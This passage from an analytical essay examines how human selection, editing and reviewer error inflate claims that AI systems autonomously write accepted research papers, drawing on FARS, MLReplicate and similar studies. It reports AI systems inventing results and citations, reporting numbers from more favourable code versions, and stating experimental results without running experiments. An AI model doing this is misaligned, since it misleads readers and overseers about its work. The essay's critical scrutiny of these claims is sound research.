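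Autoscience is correct that Carl's papers were actually accepted, while The AI Scientist's paper did not complete the review process. But if Sakana AI is right about the scores, referees were impressed by The AI Scientist's paper and not very impressed by Carl's. The scores seem to be better evidence of quality than the organisers' decision, especially when that decision came from a track meant to be inclusive. The missing meta-review for The AI Scientist's paper probably made little difference, since ICBINB's organisers had expected to accept it.

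Autoscience's remaining objection is that Sakana AI chose a niche venue for negative results. The objection has some merit because a failed idea could do well at ICBINB, whereas Carl's full-length paper and both of Zochi's workshop papers reported methods that worked. In the call for papers, which Williams circulated as *[CFP] ICLR 2025 workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, the organisers offered an award for the most surprising negative result. But they also promised to judge submissions on the usual standards of rigour, novelty, clarity, reproducibility and depth of insight. "Niche" is also a poor description, since ICBINB took work on many topics while most workshops focus on one.

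*AI-authored papers* reports that Intology ran an automated evaluation based on NeurIPS standards and gave The AI Scientist-v2 an average score below 4. The same post reports that human referees gave Zhou's workshop paper 7, 6 and 7, slightly better than the scores of The AI Scientist's successful paper. We can't conclude much from either comparison, because a competitor ran the automated evaluation and the human scores come from different referees at different workshops. People had also edited Zhou's paper but not The AI Scientist's.

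The claims of being first are still repeated, but without most of these details. In March 2026 Buntz, in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, reported the company's claim that Carl was the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research. SiliconANGLE (2026) also reported that Carl's work had needed "only minor human edits". The claim to be first dates from the short papers of early March 2025, one of which people had helped to write, while the description of minor edits fits the full-length paper announced in April. Readers who see the two together could easily think that the first AI system to pass peer review did so with no human help beyond tidied citations.

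The table shows what people did for each system. "Undisclosed" means the information is missing from Intology's announcement for Zochi, or from the accounts by AI News, Buntz and Undark for Carl.

| Entry point | Carl (ICLR workshops) | Zochi (ACL paper) | The AI Scientist-v2 (ICLR workshop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and venue | Staff chose the venues; who set the topics is undisclosed | Staff chose the domain and venue | Staff chose the theme and venue, and the field for one paper |
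| Code, data and prompts | Staff copied outputs between models; other help undisclosed | Only the domain, by Intology's account; use of workshop reviews undisclosed | Staff tailored the prompts and supplied data for one paper |
| Stopping and continuing runs | Staff gave "continue" and "stop" signals; number stopped undisclosed | Undisclosed who chose to extend the workshop version | Staff chose among 30 experiments |
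| Selecting outputs | Four early submissions and a later full-length paper; pool undisclosed | One submission; pool undisclosed | Three submissions from 37 write-ups |
| Editing text, figures and citations | Citations and formatting; also related work and language in the debut paper | Figures, citation formatting and minor writing fixes | None |
| Checking code and results | Code review, reruns and novelty checks for the early papers; undisclosed for the full-length paper | Several internal reviews; all code and results verified | Code review; staff "encouraged" repeated experiments |
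| Answering reviewers | Undisclosed | Staff wrote the rebuttal | No rebuttal stage |

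## How much does choosing the best of many papers raise the chance of acceptance?

Most of the gaps in that table concern how many papers a company had to choose from before submitting. A group with a large pool can submit several papers in the hope that one is accepted, and it can pick the ones it thinks will do best. Both tactics greatly raise the chance of an acceptance, and one can estimate by how much.

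### Submitting several papers

If a group submits k papers, each with an independent probability p of acceptance, the chance that all are rejected is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is accepted is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 20%, a group has a 49% chance of at least one acceptance with three papers and an 89% chance with ten.

Real results can follow this formula quite closely. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran their research system three times on each of five computer-systems problems, and an AI reviewer accepted six of the 15 papers (40%). When the team kept only the strongest run for each problem, the reviewer accepted four out of five (80%). The formula predicts 78% for the best of three.

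On one of the five problems, the three runs scored 1, 3 and 8 out of 10. A reader who saw only the best run would greatly overestimate how well the system usually does. But choosing the best of three didn't help The AI Scientist-v2, which the team had to adapt heavily for these problems, because none of its 15 papers was accepted.

In this comparison, the reviewer that judged the papers presumably also determined which run was strongest. Authors choosing what to submit don't have the referees' scores, so they have to guess which paper is strongest.

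### Choosing which paper to submit

How much choosing the best draft helps depends on how many drafts the authors have and how well they can predict the referees' scores. Let n be the number of drafts and r the correlation between the authors' ranking and the referees' scores. An r of 0 means the authors might as well choose at random, and an r of 1 means they can predict the scores exactly.

If the drafts' scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best of 5 drafts will score, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. This gain rises to 1.54 standard deviations for 10 drafts, 1.97 for 25, and 2.51 for 100. Authors who predict the referees imperfectly get only a fraction r of the gain. With 25 drafts and r = 0.5, the draft they choose will score, on average, about 0.5 × 1.97 = 0.98 standard deviations above the mean.

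If 20% of the drafts would pass without any selection, the bar for acceptance must be 0.84 standard deviations above the average draft, because a fifth of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. The average chosen draft is slightly above the bar instead of well below it. Scores still vary among the chosen drafts, with a standard deviation of about 0.9, so a chosen draft has about a 56% chance of acceptance. Selection has nearly tripled the acceptance rate without any edits to the papers.

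The next table gives the approximate chance of acceptance for other values, always starting from an unselected rate of 20%.

| Drafts to choose from | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 27% | 39% | 54% |
| 10 | 29% | 47% | 69% |
| 25 | 32% | 56% | 85% |
| 100 | 36% | 68% | 96% |

Each extra draft adds less to the chance of acceptance, but better judgement in choosing among them raises it a great deal. Someone with very good judgement and 10 drafts has about the same chance as someone with moderate judgement and 100. With poor judgement, the chance stays below 40% even with 100 drafts.

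An r of 0.5 seems a reasonable guess for experts. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees judged the same papers. Lu and colleagues count 99 papers that both accepted, 462 that both rejected and 203 on which the committees disagreed. If each committee applied a cutoff to a noisy score, those counts imply a correlation of about 0.5 between their scores, so someone with r = 0.5 would predict a committee's scores about as well as another committee would. The people behind an AI system might do better because they can inspect the code and the failed runs, or worse because drafts from one system are probably more alike than conference submissions and so harder to rank.

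Someone with r = 0.5 will usually miss the best draft. According to the essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an even chance of finding the best of 25 requires a correlation of about 0.86. But the authors only need a draft that is good enough to be accepted.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation treats the drafts as independent, but The AI Scientist's 24 write-ups on compositional regularization were not, because they came from at most eight experiments. If all write-ups of the same experiment would have received the same score, the team was effectively choosing among eight options, and the chance in the worked example falls from 56% to 44%. If all 24 were near-copies of one another, choosing among them would barely raise the chance above 20%.

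The scores may not follow a bell curve either. Suppose that one draft in five is sound and would pass, and that the other four have file paths where the figures should be. The acceptance rate without selection is again 20%, but now anyone who glances at the drafts can pick out a sound one, so the chance after selection is close to 100%. The normal model underestimates the effect of selection when most of the failures are obvious, and some of the faults that Sakana AI's team removed were obvious.

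The team chose its three submissions from 24, 7 and 6 write-ups, and the model can be applied to these numbers with the same caveats. If a fifth of unselected write-ups would have passed and r was 0.5, the submissions had chances of about 56%, 43% and 41%, and the chance of at least one acceptance was about 85%. Even if only one write-up in twenty would have passed, the chance of at least one acceptance was about 43%, compared with 14% for three write-ups taken at random. Treating the write-ups as independent probably makes these figures too high, while leaving out the earlier selection of ideas and experiments probably makes them too low. Still, one acceptance is not surprising even for a system that usually fails.

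*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* is one of the few papers to report scores for AI-generated papers both before and after selection. The system wrote 18 papers, six extending each of three existing studies, and one author picked the best of each six. An AI reviewer scored all 18, which averaged 5.30 out of 10, while the chosen three averaged 5.75.

The gain could have been larger, but the author was not trying to maximise the score. For one of the three studies, they chose a paper that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims. So a low r can mean that the person choosing noticed something the reviewer missed, rather than that they judged badly.

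### The average paper and the best one

In one run reported by Lu and colleagues, the older version of The AI Scientist used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to study "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly gets much better at unseen examples long after it has mastered its training data. The run began with 51 ideas and ended with 25 complete papers. The team's own AI reviewer gave these papers an average score of 3.4 and the best one 5.0.

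On the reviewer's scale, 5 means "borderline accept" at a top conference, and Lu and colleagues consider a 4 roughly borderline for a workshop. The average paper in this run was therefore below workshop standard, and the best one was above it. The team did 12 such runs, using four models on three topics. The best paper scored at least 4 in three of the runs, but the average score was below 4 in all 12.

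Both numbers should be discounted somewhat. The average leaves out the 26 ideas that never became a complete paper. The best score is probably inflated by luck, because the highest of 25 noisy scores tends to belong to a good paper that the reviewer also happened to overrate. A second review would probably be less favourable.

### How little one acceptance in three shows about the rate

Three submissions are far too few to measure an acceptance rate. One acceptance in three is compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 91%, the exact 95% confidence interval. A team would have less than a 2.5% chance of getting at least one acceptance if the true rate were below that range, and less than a 2.5% chance of getting at most one if it were above. The same method gives about 19% to 99% for Carl's three acceptances out of four, and 2.5% to 100% for Zochi's single success at ACL.

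A useful estimate would require many more papers. With 33 acceptances out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 43%. But few workshops would agree to review 100 AI-generated manuscripts, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of a reliable rate as evasion.

These intervals also describe papers that people had chosen, so they don't measure what a system produces by itself. Dividing by all 37 write-ups doesn't solve this, because no referee read 34 of them. The rate could be anywhere from 3%, if all 34 would have failed, to 95%, if all would have passed.

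Researchers could learn more from the same number of submissions by drawing them at random from everything the system wrote. Three random papers would still give a very wide interval, but it would at least be for the acceptance rate of the system's papers as a whole. Several teams could then combine their results.

### Could software do the choosing?

Sakana AI's team already has a program, the Automated Reviewer, that could choose the submissions. It uses a language model to write five reviews of a paper and then combine them into a decision, following the NeurIPS guidelines.

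Lu and colleagues tested the reviewing model on ICLR papers whose decisions were already known. For papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, it accepted 83% of those that ICLR had accepted and rejected 48% of those that ICLR had rejected. The average of the two, called balanced accuracy, is 66%. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, one committee's decisions predicted the other's with a balanced accuracy that was also 66%.

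The averages are equal, but the mistakes are very different. The Automated Reviewer wrongly accepted 52% of the rejected papers, whereas the human committee wrongly accepted 17%. The committee usually erred by rejecting papers that the other committee liked. For someone choosing from a large pool, accepting a bad draft is the more serious error, since missing a good draft matters little if there are others.

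If 20% of the drafts in a pool would pass, then at those error rates, a draft that the Automated Reviewer accepts has about a 29% chance of passing, only modestly better than a random pick. A draft that a human committee accepts has about a 41% chance.

The automated reviewer would probably be better at choosing among drafts if it were told to reject papers when unsure. When Lu and colleagues tested this instruction, the model wrongly accepted only 18% of rejected papers, though it also wrongly rejected 41% of accepted ones. They didn't adopt the instruction because balanced accuracy barely changed. But a draft that passed this stricter reviewer would have about a 45% chance of acceptance.

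The program could also rank the drafts and submit the top one, instead of accepting or rejecting each. Its agreement with ICLR's decisions corresponds to an r of about 0.5, the same as between two human committees, so in theory it could achieve the 56% in the worked example. It may fall short of that because the test used papers by people, which probably vary more in quality than 25 drafts from one system. The test was also somewhat easy, because the accepted papers were revised final versions and the rejected ones were original submissions.

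In the workshop experiment, the Automated Reviewer picked out the paper that the human referees liked, but only after the team had recalibrated its prompt for a workshop. A random pick from the three would have been right a third of the time. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they changed the prompt before or after they knew the referees' scores. Having the Automated Reviewer rank all 37 write-ups would be more informative, because it would show whether the three submissions come near the top.

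Another problem with automatic selection is that the most impressive paper may not be the most truthful. When Meng and colleagues reran the code behind 12 papers by The AI Scientist-v2, only five reported scores matched. In four of the seven failures, the system had taken the number from a different version of the code, usually one with a more favorable result. One paper reported 25.39 although the final code scored 22.79. Selection based only on the manuscript would favor the paper with the wrong number. The author who chose among the Jr. AI Scientist's papers avoided this problem by comparing them with the code and results.

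### Would the same papers have existed anyway?

Lu and colleagues defend their filtering by saying that the same papers would have existed without it, at a greater total cost. This defence works well for the claim that an AI system can write an acceptable paper. Throwing away 36 manuscripts can't improve the one that remains, so the system did write a paper that referees scored above the threshold. Lu and colleagues do assume that people's choices didn't affect how much work the system put into each idea. If someone asked for 24 write-ups on compositional regularization because the early results looked promising, an unsupervised system would have to write that many about every idea to be sure of producing the same paper, but this would only make the unfiltered process more expensive.

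But someone also has to submit the right paper. If the team had picked three of its 37 manuscripts at random, the chance of including the successful one would have been only 8%. Testing all 161 ideas would have taken about 1,600 experiments, and if each had produced one manuscript, the chance would have been about 0.2%. Some other manuscript might have been accepted instead, but a claim of reliability has to establish how often that would happen, and the defence doesn't address it. Lu and colleagues partly concede this in their supplement, where they write that the filtering "speaks to the reliability of the current pipeline".

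Submitting every manuscript would avoid choosing, but it would create more work overall, much of it for the referees. At three reviews each, the 37 manuscripts would have needed 111 reviews from a workshop that received only 43 submissions.

The defence protects the autonomy claim only if judging one's own work isn't part of research. Few scientists would accept the argument that they produce results and the rest of the community sorts the good from the bad. Lu and colleagues themselves call "taste", the sense of which strange result is a bug and which is a discovery, a key skill of expert researchers.

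Human authors also discard weak work. The other 40 papers at the workshop were presumably those their authors thought worth submitting, and nobody asked how many drafts those authors had abandoned. Selection also distorts the human literature. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), which examines how publication bias affects AI research systems, cites John Ioannidis's 2005 argument that many published findings are false under plausible assumptions about how researchers work.

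Selection doesn't make an acceptance worthless. The workshop's 70% acceptance rate describes papers that human authors had already selected, so it's fair to compare them with selected AI papers when judging quality. But the comparison doesn't support the claim of autonomy, because human authors choose which of their own papers to submit, whereas people made that choice for The AI Scientist.

The amount of selection is also likely to differ greatly between human authors and AI systems. With the same starting chance of 20% and r of 0.5, picking the best of three drafts gives about a 33% chance of acceptance, compared with 56% for the best of 25. Very few people write 25 versions of a paper by hand. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) argues that the risk of selection bias is greater with AI systems because they can quickly go through many candidates and keep the most favourable.

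### Results that a computer can check

The number of attempts matters this much because each one gives referees another chance to make a mistake. A committee that wrongly accepts 17% of weak papers will accept at least one of ten such papers about 84% of the time. Computer-checked mathematical proofs are different, because submitting a wrong proof alongside thousands of others doesn't make it more likely to pass the checker.

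On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and a computer checked it. Most of those agents may well have produced nothing of use, which would raise the cost of the proof without weakening it. The argument that the result would have existed anyway is much stronger here than for the workshop papers, because the checker can pick out a correct proof without relying on anyone's scientific taste.

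People still have to choose the problem and make sure the formal statement expresses it correctly. The checker tests only whether the proof is correct, so it can't settle how independently the AI worked, which is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

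Machine learning papers allow a limited version of the same check. A program can rerun the code and compare the results with the paper's numbers, as Meng and colleagues did. A paper that fails this check is wrong, even if referees liked it. But a paper that passes can still address a pointless question or compare its method with weak alternatives, and a referee has to judge that.

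## How good are AI-generated papers when nobody chooses among them?

The worked examples above used a guess that a fifth of a system's drafts would pass review if nobody chose among them. Measuring the real share requires judging *unselected output*, meaning everything a system produced in a run, before anyone removes the weaker items. Few groups have done this because it means reading a lot of poor papers. The studies that come close suggest that a fifth is about right by some standards and far too high by others.

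### A batch of 166 papers

The largest batch comes from FARS (Fully Automated Research System), which the company Analemma ran for 417 hours. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the system finished 166 papers about AI for roughly $1,120 each. The company put all of them online with their code, logs and results.

People gave FARS nine starting topics, such as memory in AI agents and continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones). The system could go beyond these topics, and 94 of the papers did. The company also supplied ready-made software and a library of advice on research tools, capped the computing budget, and ruled out experiments that needed human annotators. According to Tang and colleagues, nobody intervened in a project while it ran. People did much less than in The AI Scientist's workshop experiment.

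Nobody removed weak papers from the batch, but the 166 papers may not include every attempt. Software screened the ideas before any experiments began, and Tang and colleagues don't say how many projects started without producing a paper. The papers' identification numbers run to at least 328, so perhaps half of the numbered projects never finished, though the gaps could have another cause.

The company advertised for volunteers to review the papers and, from 583 applicants, selected 88 who had reviewed papers before. Of these, 55 wrote 282 usable reviews, which covered 140 papers and left 26 without any. They used ICLR's rating scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the mark for acceptance. They also had to check each paper against its code, logs and raw results, and record any integrity violation, such as an invented citation or a number that contradicted the logs.

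| Rating | Share of the 282 reviews | Share of these reviews that recorded an integrity violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 17.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 or 10 | 0% | – |

The average rating was 3.17. Reviewers recommended acceptance in 18% of reviews, close to the guess of a fifth. But conferences rarely rely on one reviewer, and the papers did much worse when several had to agree.

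Tang and colleagues count 16 papers (11.4% of those reviewed) with an average score of 6. No reviewer gave more than a 6, so each of these papers got a 6 from every reviewer, but 14 of them had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with two or three reviews, only 2 got all sixes, which could be due to luck alone. Those 95 papers received 36 sixes in 237 reviews, and if the sixes had been assigned at random, about one paper would have received all sixes. The reviews are therefore not enough to identify a small group of papers that experts agree are good.

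Requiring a 6 from every reviewer is strict, though, because an area chair can accept a paper despite one reviewer's doubts. By a looser standard, 39% of the reviewed papers averaged at least 4, one step below the acceptance score.

It's hard to say whether these reviewers were tougher than ordinary ones. They were told not to penalise short papers and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution, which should have raised the scores. Reading the code and logs probably lowered them, since conference referees seldom look that closely. The reviewers also chose which papers to review, and they weren't fully independent of the company, since the published list of reviewers includes two of the six people who wrote *FARS*. Tang and colleagues don't say how many reviews those two wrote.

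Reviewers' main complaint was about the experiments, which they criticised in 93% of reviews, including every review that gave a 6. Their most common objection was that the experiments covered too few datasets or settings. On a scale from 1 to 4, they gave the papers an average of 2.46 for presentation and 2.00 for contribution. They praised some aspect of the method in 64% of reviews, novelty in 32%, and a detailed analysis of what had gone wrong in 18%.

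Reviewers recorded integrity violations in 39 of the 140 papers, or 28%. Tang and colleagues had an AI model sort the written comments. Among the reviews that recorded a violation, it found 20 describing methods or comparisons that did not exist or did not match the code, 16 describing fabricated or untraceable results, and 13 describing false citations.

Violations were much rarer in reviews with high ratings (see table). Tang and colleagues infer that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. They may be right, but a reviewer who discovers an invented result will also lower the paper's rating because of it, and some reviewers who gave a 6 may have missed the problem.

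People made one choice at the end, when the company picked three papers to post on arXiv, a public archive for research papers, after staff had checked their facts, citations and consistency with the files. According to Tang and colleagues, this check left the ideas, experiments and results unchanged. Each paper had ratings of 6, 6 and 4. One reviewer had raised integrity concerns about one of them, and Tang and colleagues don't explain how the check settled those concerns.

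### Six systems with the same topics

FARS mostly worked on topics it had found itself, so its scores reflect both its choice of questions and its ability to answer them. *MLReplicate* mostly removed the effect of that choice by giving six systems research questions already known to be worth asking. It reduced each of eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025 to a specification of its hypotheses, experimental design and main findings, then adapted the specification to the input each system expected.

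Of the 48 planned runs, three produced nothing, even after repeated attempts, and eight produced manuscripts shorter than the three-page minimum. Three AI reviewers built for a conference on AI scientists read the remaining 37 papers and accepted ten, which is 27% of the papers but only 21% of the planned runs. The 21% figure is the better guide to reliability because it counts the failed runs.

Agent Laboratory got five acceptances from eight runs, while The AI Scientist-v2 got none from eight. Meng and colleagues' AI reviewer also rejected all 15 of their papers from The AI Scientist-v2, so the system had no acceptances in 23 attempts across the two studies. That record is very different from one success in three submissions, although in both studies outsiders had adapted the system to tasks it wasn't designed for, and Sakana AI's own staff might have got better results.

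Three human experts then reviewed each of the ten accepted papers, knowing that AI systems had written them. Their average ratings mostly fell between "borderline reject" and "reject", although one paper by Agent Laboratory got a "strong accept" from one expert. The experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. So the 21% success rate depends on AI reviewers that rated these papers much higher than the experts did.

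No expert read the 27 papers that the AI reviewers rejected, so some of those may have been better than the accepted ones. The experts' and AI reviewers' overall scores correlated at only 0.29 on the ten papers both groups judged. That figure is very uncertain with so few papers, but it gives little reason to trust the AI reviewers' choice.

Even the 59% figure may be too low. One of the systems, CycleResearcher, reports experimental results in its papers without running any experiments. Yet the experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims in only 33% of their evaluations of its papers, the lowest share for any system they reviewed. The benchmark included no check of the underlying experiments, and fluent text seems to have hidden the problem.

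*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Luo and colleagues in which an auditor detected flaws with 53.7% accuracy from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the files from the research process. FARS's reviewers had such files, so their low scores are more believable than the higher scores AI papers have received from referees who saw only a PDF.

### How much correction the papers needed

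The MLReplicate team also compared how much human correction each system's papers needed before review. Team members could fix formatting, match citations to the reference list and reposition figures, but they could not change the scientific content. They describe the amount of correction only in words, without hours or edit counts.

CycleResearcher needed the most human intervention. Agent Laboratory and the first version of The AI Scientist needed less, mainly to fix citation formatting and figures. The AI Scientist-v2, AI Researcher and Tiny Scientist needed equally little.

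Needing little correction was not a sign of good research. Agent Laboratory needed more than The AI Scientist-v2 and did far better in the automated review, while the experts unanimously gave AI Researcher's only accepted paper a "strong reject". That's because the measure counts only the repairs the team allowed itself to make. The team writes that The AI Scientist-v2 had trouble producing coherent long reports "without heavy human intervention", but the rules didn't permit such help, so its papers counted as needing little correction.

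People had also tidied the ten accepted papers. Without these corrections, the papers would probably have done somewhat worse, at least with readers who care about missing references.

### An early test of the first AI Scientist

The first independent test of this kind came out in February 2025, just before the companies announced their acceptances. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tried the original AI Scientist on a topic from their own field, reducing the energy use of recommendation software. They compared its work to that of an unmotivated undergraduate, a verdict that DW repeated.

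They supplied two ideas, and the system added ten. Five of the 12 experiments (42%) failed because the system could not fix errors in its own code. The other seven each led to a manuscript, so nobody removed any paper from this batch either.

The seven manuscripts had a median of five references, and only five of their 34 references combined dated from 2020 or later. Four manuscripts had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated material or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". Four contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the system planned to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. In another paper, it described a method as energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up.

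The system also judged all 12 ideas to be new, though they included well-known techniques. Its built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven papers, but that is weak evidence of their quality, because it also rejected four of five human-written papers that referees had accepted.

Beel and colleagues still spent 15 hours writing the starting code and about ten more thinking of ideas, reading the output and refining results, which comes to about 3.5 hours per manuscript.

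This was a small test with one dataset and a 2024 model, and the people who ran it also judged the results, so it is weak evidence about current systems. Some of the faults have persisted, though. In MLReplicate, experts found the placeholder "[Dataset Name]" where AI Researcher should have named its data, and FARS's reviewers were still finding invented results in 2026.

### Measuring success on every task

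Newer evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which covers coding agents that the company's researchers use to develop its models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

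A task that an agent failed lowers the success rate in these figures, whereas an announcement of an accepted paper leaves out the failed drafts that nobody submitted. The figures also record human help separately from success. In OpenAI's September report, as The Rundown AI describes it, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Counting only the successes would have made the agents look far more independent than they were, and an announcement of an accepted paper does the same unless it also lists what people did.

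But people chose the tasks, and a researcher who knows what an agent is good at will hand over those jobs and keep the rest, so 46% is not the success rate for research in general. From August to mid-October, the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve models. If researchers handed over more monitoring, the overall rate would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain part of the increase since March.

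According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in the September report left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If many of those tasks failed, the true success rates were lower. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison, which may not have the same problem.

A paper also takes much more work than a single two-to-four-hour task. If a project required five such tasks in a row, and an agent had an independent 46% chance of completing each one, it would finish the project unaided only 2% of the time. This estimate is probably too low, because the same reasoning predicts a success rate of about 21% on tasks twice as long, and the measured rate was 35%. An agent can also try again after a failure. Even so, the success rate on single tasks likely overstates how often an agent could complete a whole study.

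Someone also has to decide which tasks are worth doing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so this division of labour may be changing.

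Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The percentage is of all the company's research work, which avoids the problem of people delegating only the easy jobs. But the work is supervised, and the ratings come partly from Claude itself.

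### How big is the gap between selected and unselected papers?

FARS's papers appear to have done far worse in review than those from The AI Scientist and Carl. Referees favoured one of The AI Scientist's three submissions, and workshops accepted three of Carl's first four. Of the 95 FARS papers that had several reviews, 2 got a 6 from every reviewer. The AI Scientist's successful paper, which scored 6, 7 and 6, would have stood out among those 95.

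Much of this difference comes from the standards. FARS's reviewers applied the acceptance threshold of the main ICLR conference and could see the code, while the workshop referees applied a lower threshold and saw only the paper. If an average of 4 on FARS's scale were enough for a workshop, about 39% of the reviewed papers would get in, and the gap in acceptance rates would nearly disappear. Nobody knows whether a 4 from these reviewers matches a workshop's threshold, so the acceptance rates don't show how much selection contributed.

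The systems also belong to different generations. Tang and colleagues ran an AI reviewer from Stanford on the published papers of several systems. The three released papers by The AI Scientist-v2, apparently the workshop submissions, averaged 2.40 out of 10, while FARS's 165 scored papers averaged 5.00. If these scores are accurate, the average FARS paper from 2026 was better than the papers people had picked as The AI Scientist's best a year earlier, and progress in the systems mattered more than selection.

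That comparison is weak evidence, and Tang and colleagues offer it "for reference only". Three papers is a very small sample, and the company that built FARS ran the test. The AI reviewer also gave FARS much higher scores than human reviewers did, whose average was 3.23.

Comparing papers from the same system avoids the difference in generations. The three papers that Analemma chose for arXiv averaged 5.33, about two points above the average for all the reviewed papers. On FARS's scale, that is the difference between a fairly clear rejection and a borderline case. The gap is probably inflated, because Analemma posted those papers in June 2026, after the reviews had closed in April, and could pick ones that had been lucky with their reviewers. In the Jr. AI Scientist study, the gain was only 0.45 points. Selection therefore seems to add between half a point and two points out of ten. That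 is enough to get a borderline paper accepted, but not to get a typical FARS paper into a top conference.

Neither FARS nor MLReplicate put ordinary human submissions through the same review. Human papers might also lose points if referees searched their code and logs for contradictions, so the low scores don't show how much worse the AI papers are than human ones. Including some human papers, without telling the reviewers which were which, would have made the difference much easier to judge.

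The batches are also quickly becoming outdated. MLReplicate's systems mostly ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old when the study came out in May 2026, and FARS had finished its papers by March. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since tested newer public models on skills that matter for AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these skills are also getting harder to measure. A batch from the newest models might score much higher. Human selection would then add less to the acceptance rate, because most papers would pass anyway.

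## What do human repairs keep reviewers from seeing?

The volunteers who reviewed the FARS papers could open the code and logs behind each one. Conference referees usually see only a PDF, and in the best-known cases people had either corrected that PDF or picked it partly because it looked clean. Companies tend to call such corrections minor, and they often change only a few words, but a very small fault can get a paper rejected.

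The conference that accepted Zochi's paper in 2025 enforced this strictly a year later. While checking the final versions of papers it had accepted after peer review, ACL (2026) found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 of them and rejected those papers. They would have stayed accepted if their authors had checked the bibliographies before submitting.

The public archive arXiv now bans authors for a year if their paper clearly shows that nobody checked an AI model's output. According to an explanation quoted by 404 Media, such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper". Examples include invented references and notes left by a chatbot, such as an instruction to "fill it in with the real numbers from your experiments". Anyone could delete that note in seconds, and readers would then lose the clearest sign that the numbers in the table were made up.

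### What a visible fault tells a referee

Lu and colleagues published examples of drafts they discarded for faulty presentation. Some had question marks in place of citations because the system's citation labels didn't match its reference list, and some lacked a figure because the system gave the wrong file path. Others repeated a figure or were the wrong length.

These faults suggest that the author never looked properly at the finished PDF, and a referee would reasonably wonder what else the author hadn't checked. None of the faults shows that an experiment was wrong.

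Some evidence supports this suspicion. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many references in scientific papers point to works that don't exist. In manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected, the share of such references had reached 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the share in manuscripts they accepted. The moderators don't systematically check references, so they presumably rejected most of these manuscripts for other reasons, and false references therefore seem to accompany other problems.

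Repairing a draft's visible faults can make reviewers underestimate the risk of hidden errors. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 40% of a system's drafts hide a serious error in the experiment. Of these, 60% have a visible fault, compared with 20% of drafts without such an error. A draft with a visible fault therefore has a 67% chance of hiding a serious error, and a clean draft has a 25% chance. If someone repairs every visible fault but leaves the hidden errors, all the drafts look clean, and a referee who goes by appearances will put the risk at 25% when it is 40%.

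Discarding the faulty drafts is less misleading, because the remaining ones do have a 25% risk. It hides only that 36% of the drafts had visible faults, which matters for the reliability claim.

However, discarding drafts has this advantage only if they describe different experiments, and many of The AI Scientist's write-ups described the same experiment. Picking the clean write-up of an experiment doesn't make the experiment more likely to be sound.

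The quality of the writing used to be another clue for referees. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the complexity of the writing in preprints with whether a journal or conference later published them. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance among papers with such signs. They found the same pattern in referees' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

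These are correlations from 2024 and earlier, and the method for detecting AI help is imperfect. But if sophisticated prose no longer indicates careful work, referees have more use for broken citations and missing figures as signs of careless work, and people repair those faults.

### How often do referees miss false references?

Repairing a fault changes a referee's decision only if the referee would have noticed the fault, and referees miss a lot of false references. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) searched all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at three leading language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops. Software extracted about 742,000 references, kept those that seemed to point to the field's main archives, and flagged 4,104 whose titles matched no known paper. The team then checked these by hand.

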